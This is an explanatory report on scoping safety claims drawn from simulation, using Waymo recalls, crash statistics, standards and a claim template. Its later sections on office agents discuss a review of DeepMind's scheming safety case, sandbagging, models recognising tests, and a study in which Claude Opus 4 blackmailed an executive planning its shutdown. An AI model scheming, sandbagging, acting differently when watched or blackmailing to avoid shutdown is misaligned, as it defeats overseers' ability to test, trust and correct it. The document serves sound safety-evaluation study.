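NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix on 6 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents had occurred after the fix. This refutes a claim that the problem was solved, but it does not show that the fix was useless. The period after the fix was almost six times as long as the two months before it. If weekly mileage had stayed the same and the fix had prevented 80% of later incidents, slightly more than half of all incidents would still have occurred after it.

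### Freeway construction zones in 2026

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the fault to software that failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

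The problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix in late November, and that the company said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

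A "no collision" rule would have missed these failures too. The first recall report does not describe any simulated tests, so although the June fix covered a condition Waymo already knew about, we cannot conclude that the company had simulated closed lanes and that the simulator was wrong. The later incidents may also have involved layouts that any such tests left out. The counts of 13 incidents before the fix and 11 after it do not show whether the fix reduced the incident rate, because calculating the rate requires the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

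In the school-bus fault, a feature for keeping out of the way of buses overrode the rule to stay stopped. In the freeway fault, avoiding one hazard could take priority over staying out of a closed lane. Each behaviour makes sense by itself and could pass its own tests, so a developer has to test situations in which these behaviours conflict.

### Ten billion simulated miles

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, makes a similar point in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview for the Chinese business news site Yicai (肖, 2026). In his view, automated driving involves about 15 kinds of manoeuvre. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they must also verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres allow 225 sequences of two and 3,375 of three, before any variation in traffic or weather.

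Sifakis dismissed as technically meaningless an unnamed American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He says companies must show how simulated miles relate to real driving and state the test conditions, such as weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. His more basic objection is that the industry has no coverage criterion, an accepted way to show that tests have covered every dangerous situation. He says conventional software has such criteria, and that without one there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

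Sifakis has a stake because he advises Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030, but real crash data support his doubts. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles. At that rate, 10 billion miles of realistic traffic would include about 12,800 crashes, many of them perhaps caused by other drivers. Zero crashes would suggest that the simulated traffic was much too easy, or that the count included only some kinds of crash.

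Simulated miles can still help find faults and compare software versions. To judge what a mileage total adds to a safety claim, a reader needs to know how many different scenarios it includes, how many of the miles used the current software and what counted as an accident. This information is missing from the interview with Sifakis and from Waymo's recall reports on school buses and construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes Waymo's expansion process as including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, which provide a different kind of evidence from simulation.

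### Crash comparisons with human drivers

Real mileage avoids the reality gap. Waymo's figures from September 2026 cover 271 million driverless miles, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's main result as 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These two numbers imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

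The crash counts allow a rough estimate of how much of each result could be luck:

| | Waymo's figures, September 2026 | Independent study, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles | 271 million | about 50 million |
| Type of crash | causing injury | all crashes in the study |
| Waymo crashes | about 185 | about 64 |
| Expected for human drivers | about 1,026 | about 203 |
| Reduction | 82% | 68% |
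| Rough 95% interval | 79% to 84% | 60% to 76% |

These intervals treat the crashes as independent and the human rate as exactly known, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even so, luck alone cannot plausibly explain either result. The important question is whether the human and driverless miles are comparable.

Whether a report uses counts or rates also matters. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that crashes per mile fell.

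### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, objects to the conclusion that robotaxis are safer than people, partly because the software keeps changing. The school-bus fault supports this objection. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the release that caused the fault, so those miles could not have revealed it. But a low crash rate over many releases is evidence that the company's development process usually produces software that avoids crashes. That is a reason to expect the next release to be good, though the release still needs testing.

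Koopman also warns that a good record in some cities does not establish safety in new ones. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, and an average can hide a poor result in one of them. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the overall reduction in crashes. Even within one city, a record built mostly on streets provides little evidence about safety around closed freeway lanes.

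Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison, because at the national rate human drivers would have only about three fatalities in 271 million miles. A death rate also depends on the kinds of road on which the miles were driven.

Another objection is that the comparisons include empty miles, when a robotaxi has no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. But empty miles can explain only part of the 82% difference. Even if half of all 271 million miles were empty and injury crashes only ever hurt people inside the car being counted, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,026 to 513, and Waymo's 185 would still be 64% lower.

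Koopman considers the human baselines weak too, especially those that use data from the COVID-19 pandemic. But if Waymo only matched human drivers, its own comparison would have to overstate the human injury-crash rate by a factor of 5.5, and the independent study would have to overstate the human crash rate by a factor of 3.2. Errors that large seem unlikely, so there is strong evidence that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers, on average, on the roads it has used so far.

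That average does not show whether the cars stop properly for school buses or stay out of closed lanes. It can also leave out harm to others, such as when a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries but accepted that its behaviour around school buses "should be better". Both statements can be true, and a safety claim has to make clear which one it concerns.

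### When to narrow or withdraw a claim

A single incident can refute a claim that something never happens, but testing a claim about a rate requires the number of incidents and the number of miles driven. Suppose a company claims at most one closed-lane entry per 10 million freeway miles. If the claim is true, the chance of at least one entry in the first 5 million miles is up to 39%, so a single entry is weak evidence against it. The chance of three or more is at most 1.4%, so three entries are a good reason to withdraw the claim. This calculation assumes that the entries are independent, so seven cars driving into the same closure should be treated as closer to one event than to seven.

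The explanation for an incident determines how much of the claim has to change:

| Event | Change to the claim |
| --- | --- |
| A failure in a condition that the tests left out | Exclude the condition until tests cover it |
| A real failure that the simulator passes on replay | Withdraw every result that depends on the faulty part of the simulator |
| A harm missing from the failure definition | Add it and rescore the stored runs |
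| The same failure after a fix | Withdraw the claim that the fix works, and restrict operation |
| More incidents than the claimed rate allows | Withdraw the claimed rate |
| A new release, city or type of road | Suspend the claim for whatever the change affects until new tests support it |

When replaying an incident reveals an error in the simulator, that error can affect the most results. If the simulated brakes are too strong, for example, every test passed by a narrow margin is in doubt, including those in scenarios unrelated to the incident. A harm that the tests didn't count is often the easiest problem to correct, because a developer who kept full recordings can apply a new rule to them without running the simulations again.

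Companies already narrow their operations after some failures. Waymo disclosed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. According to NHTSA, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent fix. California's freeway ban also narrows Waymo's operations, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that it will last until the company demonstrates effective corrective action.

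Cruise, by contrast, at first kept its fleet running after the dragging. Its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. The crash may well have been rare, but the other cars still had the fault that caused the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles.

The developer of the lane-change policy has no fleet, but can learn from other companies' incidents. Because highway-v0 has no closed lanes, the 1,000 episodes provide no evidence about the situation that led Waymo to pull its cars off the freeways. The developer could add a row to the coverage table with two bins, "all lanes open" and "a lane closed". Coverage would rise slightly, from 8 of 20 bins to 9 of 22, because every episode had all lanes open, but readers would learn more from the empty "a lane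 closed" bin than from the higher percentage.

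## Stating the scope of a safety claim

Twelve lines hold most of what a reader needs to judge a claim that rests on simulation. Here is the developer's version for the running case:

| Line | Entry for the 1,000 episodes |
| --- | --- |
| System and version | Policy 1.0: network file, training seed, highway-env version and settings |
| Intended use and ODD | Lane changes on divided motorways with 2 to 4 lanes per direction, day and night, dry and wet |
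| Failure | Any collision of the tested car within 40 seconds |
| Scenario source and frequencies | Default generator of highway-v0; no data on real frequencies |
| Coverage | 9 of 22 bins; 1 of 2,592 combinations; share of real driving unknown |
| Search for failures | None |
| Failures found, fixed and left | None found |
| Failure rate | 0 in 1,000; at most 0.3% per episode at 95% confidence |
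| Assumptions of any proof | No proof |
| Match with reality | No comparison |
| Exclusions | Curves, ramps, exits, trucks, closed lanes, wet roads, darkness, inattentive or aggressive drivers, sensor errors |
| Conditions that void the claim | Retraining; any change to the simulator, its settings or the policy's inputs |

### What each line is for

Retraining produces a different policy under the same name, so a name like "the lane-change policy" does not identify a system. Under the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), manufacturers give the approved software an identification number. They also store every simulator version that produced certification data, and must be able to trace each result to the version that produced it.

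The intended use should include the decision the claim is meant to support. Choosing which of two policies to develop further takes much less evidence than putting one on a public road.

The failure definition needs a time limit and should cover harm to others. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example that suits a lane-change policy. The vehicle must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s². Some of the 1,000 clean episodes might violate this requirement.

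The scenario line states whether the runs were drawn at random from real use, because only then does the share of failed runs estimate the failure rate in real use. A coverage figure needs a denominator, since "41%" could mean 41% of bins, combinations or hours of driving. If the developer searched for failures, they give the search method, its limits and the number of runs. An entry of "none" for the search means that nobody tried to make the policy fail.

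"Zero failures" can describe a policy that never failed or one that the developer repaired after every failure. An entry such as "14 failures found, 11 fixed by retraining, 3 left, each with a car approaching from behind more than 15 m/s faster than the policy's car" is more useful. Users can see which situations to avoid, and reviewers can see that tests from before the retraining no longer apply to the current policy.

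A rate needs a unit and a confidence level, and a proof needs its numerical limits, such as the hardest braking it allows for. To show how well the simulation matches reality, the developer reports how many simulated passes and failures they repeated in physical tests and how each test turned out.

Exclusions are conditions within the intended use that the tests left out. Listing one protects people only if someone or something can keep the system out of that condition. The lane-change policy receives no information about the weather, so a person or another program would have to keep it from driving in the rain.

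The last line states when the claim expires. Either a software change or performance on the road can end a claim. In the EU, manufacturers must show every year that performance in service is consistent with what they assessed before launch.

### From "verified safe" to a supported statement

The evidence does not support the developer's original "verified safe for highway driving", but it does support this:

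> Policy 1.0 had no collisions in 1,000 random 40-second episodes of highway-v0 at its default settings. With 95% confidence, it collides in at most 0.3% of such episodes. All episodes used a straight four-lane road, exact observations and simulated drivers who react at once, so these results do not give a crash rate for real roads.

This assumes that the developer tested only one policy and did not restart the count after a collision. The new statement is enough to justify harder tests, though it may seem to undersell months of work.

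A stronger statement needs more evidence. Suppose the developer narrows the ODD to dry motorways in daylight, trains a second version and obtains all of the following:

- recordings of traffic that represent this ODD, and a simulator that reproduces all but 0.5% of the recorded scenarios at their real frequencies
- 10,000 collision-free runs drawn from that simulator, with realistic sensor noise and delay
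- a search of 20,000 runs that finds no collision, although the same search breaks an earlier version within 200 runs
- 60 randomly chosen simulated passes, each repeated once on a test track without a collision

The developer could then write:

> On dry motorways in daylight, policy 2.0 collides in at most 0.53% of 40-second scenarios (95% confidence), if simulated results hold on the road. A search of 20,000 runs found no collisions. Sixty track tests of scenarios that the policy had passed in simulation also produced no collisions, but the policy could still fail up to 5% of such scenarios on the track.

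The bound is 0.995 × 0.03% + 0.5%, or 0.53%. This is higher than the original 0.3%, but the claim is stronger because it covers motorway traffic rather than one generator's default settings. As with any untested share, more simulated runs would barely lower the bound. The 5% is a bigger problem, and reducing it to 0.5% would take about 600 collision-free track runs. Even then, nobody could call the policy as safe as a human driver, because 0.53% per scenario is more than 1,000 times the human crash rate.

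### How a safety case connects claim and evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. The evidence, such as test logs, establishes facts. The argument explains why those facts support the claim. Developers usually split a large claim into smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

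A reviewer can attack every part of the chain:

| Part | In the running case | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | At most 0.3% of default episodes end in a collision | Look for harm that the wording leaves out, such as forcing another car to brake hard |
| Argument | The zero-failure bound applies because the runs are independent and the policy did not change | Look for a way that the log could be accurate and the claim still false, such as 100 random seeds used ten times each |
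| Evidence | A log of 1,000 episodes | Run a policy that is known to crash, and check that the log records its crashes |

Reviewers can also ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used this question to review a safety case for a language model in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In the running case, a policy that crashes once in 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 37% for one that crashes once in 1,000 and 0.004% for one that crashes once in 100. A clean record is therefore about 21,000 times as likely with the best policy as with the worst, but only 2.5 times as likely as with the middle one. Because trucks never appeared, a clean record is equally likely whether or not the policy can handle them.

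Developers tend to look for evidence that their system is safe. Barrett and colleagues countered this by setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's analysis.

### What standards and regulations ask for

No rulebook asks for exactly these twelve lines, but most of the lines have a counterpart in at least one of six documents. Three are voluntary standards and three are regulations or mandatory standards:

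| Document | Status in December 2026 | Main demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary; first published in 2020 | A safety case, independent assessment, and indicators that reveal when a claim has stopped being true |
| ISO 34502 | Voluntary; published in 2022 | Scenario-based tests for automated driving on motorways, focused on foreseeable and preventable dangers |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary; published in 2022 | An argument that the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable |
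| EU 2022/1426 | In force; amended in March 2026 | Evidence that the simulator is credible, plus physical tests |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | An audited safety management system, a safety case, credible test methods and monitoring in service |
| GB 44721-2026 (China) | Mandatory from 1 July 2027 | Simulation, track and road tests, a safety file and confirmation tests |

The EU regulation has the most detailed rules on simulation. Manufacturers write a "simulation handbook" that lists the scenarios they used to check the simulator and the limits of each parameter. They must justify how far simulated results may differ from real ones given each test's purpose, identify the inputs that affect the results most, estimate the uncertainty, and add safety margins where necessary. The authority may check the simulator with physical tests. This process defines when the manufacturer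 may use the simulator as evidence.

One requirement is that the validation scenarios be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside them, but no finite set of comparisons can guarantee this.

Approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations", and the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. For lane changes, these include a motorcycle approaching from behind, an equally fast vehicle following in the next lane, and another driver moving into the same gap. The developer's clean record in highway-v0 would be a poor guide to how the policy would do in these tests, because highway-v0 has no motorcycles and the policy receives little information about traffic behind it.

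The EU rules cover driverless vehicles on fixed routes or in defined areas, and automated parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for parking and left the rules on simulation unchanged. A UN regulation on driver assistance systems, which support a driver who remains responsible, also has an annex on the credibility of simulation.

UN Regulation No. 185 will apply more widely. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the benchmark as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must show that their test methods are credible, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated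 driving systems* lists simulation, track tests and road tests among these methods.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the new rules in June 2026. One of them, Regulation No. 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within the six months allowed by a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation No. 185. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also requires a safety case and validation by virtual, track and real-world tests.

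On 30 July 2026, China approved GB 44721-2026, a safety standard for cars, buses and trucks that drive themselves, including those in which a person must take over on request. China's industry ministry (2026) says that the driving system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver and pose no unreasonable risk to anyone. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests during development. An unofficial guide, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), says that inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety file and run confirmation tests under separate national standards for the track, the road and simulation.

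Joseph Sifakis, who dismissed the claim of ten billion simulated miles, prefers the Chinese approach of compliance testing. In the interview with 肖, he says American companies mostly publish their own statistics, without clear rules for proving safety. He thinks compliance testing may slow the technology down but will be an advantage in the long run. However, compliance tests do not supply the coverage criterion that he says the whole industry lacks.

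Results from fixed tests are easy to compare, but a manufacturer can tune a system to pass the tests, which recreates the problem of the narrow simulation. A safety case can cover whatever is dangerous about a particular system, but the manufacturer writes it, so its value depends on the reviewer. Combining the two, as the EU and China do, seems sensible, because a safety case can cover conditions missing from the tests, and physical tests chosen by the authority can expose a weak safety case.

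### Language-model agents in mock workplaces

The template also works for software agents. Suppose a company builds an office agent, a language model that reads email and operates other programs. The company tests it on 500 tasks in a mock workplace with invented staff, inboxes and files. The agent never sends confidential data to an outsider, and the company calls it "verified safe for office work".

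If the test tasks are independent draws from the agent's real work, the zero-failure bound is 0.6% per task. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could leak data up to 60 times a day and still be consistent with the test results. If the company's engineers made up the tasks, even that bound applies only to tasks like theirs.

The version line has to include the agent's instructions, tools, memory and permissions as well as the model, because an agent that can only draft emails is less dangerous than one that can send them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The safety claim should no longer be considered valid after such an update.

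Khlaaf proposes an operational design domain for AI systems, and argues that without one, assessing a general-purpose model is intractable because it has too many possible uses. She compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design and not aircraft in general. Her AI ODD has five categories, which the company could fill in like this:

| Category | Office agent |
| --- | --- |
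| Application | Scheduling and customer email at one insurance company |
| Users and other people affected | Trained staff, and customers who never agreed to deal with an agent |
| Vector (where a hazard can enter) | Incoming email, attachments, connections to other programs |
| Protected characteristics | Customers' age, disability, language and so on |
| Assets | Customer records, payment systems, the company's computers |

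The last two categories describe who and what the agent could harm, so the list is partly a hazard checklist. A company that uses it still has to state limits, such as "English-language email only" or "no payments". Khlaaf also does not specify how to estimate the probability of each hazard.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument is that a scheming model would need stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. The evidence is a set of tests in which the model did not reliably show these abilities.

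Barrett and colleagues reviewed this case with a team of six over three months, about four person-months of work. Several of the gaps they found correspond to lines of the template:

- **Failure:** the case does not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
- **System:** it is unclear whether the claim covers only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
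- **Intended use:** the claim applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- **Conditions that void the claim:** the case does not say what behaviour would invalidate it, although developers are actively improving some of the abilities that the model is supposed to lack.

They also disputed the argument's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Their counterexamples were a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012. Neither involved stealth. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, but they put the CrowdStrike losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, so only the CrowdStrike counterexample holds.

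According to one assessment, the tests moderately support the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the same claim about actual deployment. The same assessment would fit many driving simulations.

The review team had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged the case by the stricter standard for deployment. They praised the clarity of its argument and described its gaps as typical of the field.

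### When the agent recognises the test

Barrett and colleagues also object that the safety case does not rule out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. More generally, a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline and 50% for random guessing. Both people and models recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in chats.

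*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) linked models' behaviour to whether they recognised a test. It placed models in fictional companies as email agents, and in one scenario the agent could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

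These percentages do not prove that recognising the test caused the difference, because the model itself sorted the runs into the two groups, and what it writes may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The 55.1% is also not a rate for ordinary office work, since the scenario was designed to tempt the model. But if an agent with these two rates took 90% of mock tasks for tests, its measured rate would be 0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1%, or about 11%. In the same situation at a real company, if the agent believed the situation was real, the rate would be 55.1%, about five times as high.

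More runs in the same mock workplace would only measure the 11% more precisely. Comparing simulation with reality is also harder for an agent than for a car, because the agent may recognise a staged test even in a real office.

The company can at least report how often the agent mentioned being in a test, and give the results separately for the other runs. If the agent mentioned it in 400 of the 500 clean runs, the remaining 100 support a bound of 3% instead of 0.6%. Even 3% may be too optimistic, since an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it. For agents, the template therefore needs an extra line with the recognition rate and how the testers measured it. Both studies used models from 2025, so a company should measure the version it plans to deploy.

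### What belongs in the abstract

A reasonable objection is that few people read long lists of caveats. Someone who reads only the abstract or a news report won't see a twelve-line table, and a developer can hide a serious gap among trivial ones.

The remedy is to put the most important limits in the same sentence as the result, or right after it. For the lane-change policy, two sentences are enough:

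> In 1,000 simulated 40-second episodes on a straight highway with cooperative traffic, the policy had no collisions (95% upper bound: 0.3% per episode). We did not test aggressive drivers, sensor errors or a physical car.

An abstract should name the system, the test conditions, the number of runs, the result with its bound, and the gap most likely to change a reader's decision. Known failures take priority over untested conditions. For example, Yan and colleagues should have put the 13.4% collision rate with forced lane changes next to the 0.00% in ordinary traffic in their abstract.

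Some people will still read the full template, including approval authorities, outside reviewers and engineers who want to reuse the system. Barrett and colleagues spent part of their four person-months working out hazards and system boundaries that were missing from the safety case. With a completed template, they could have started examining the evidence sooner, though they would still have had some objections.

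The title needs the same care, because it is often the only part people repeat. An accurate title for the 1,000 episodes would be "Collision-free lane changes in highway-env" rather than "Safe lane changes on highways."
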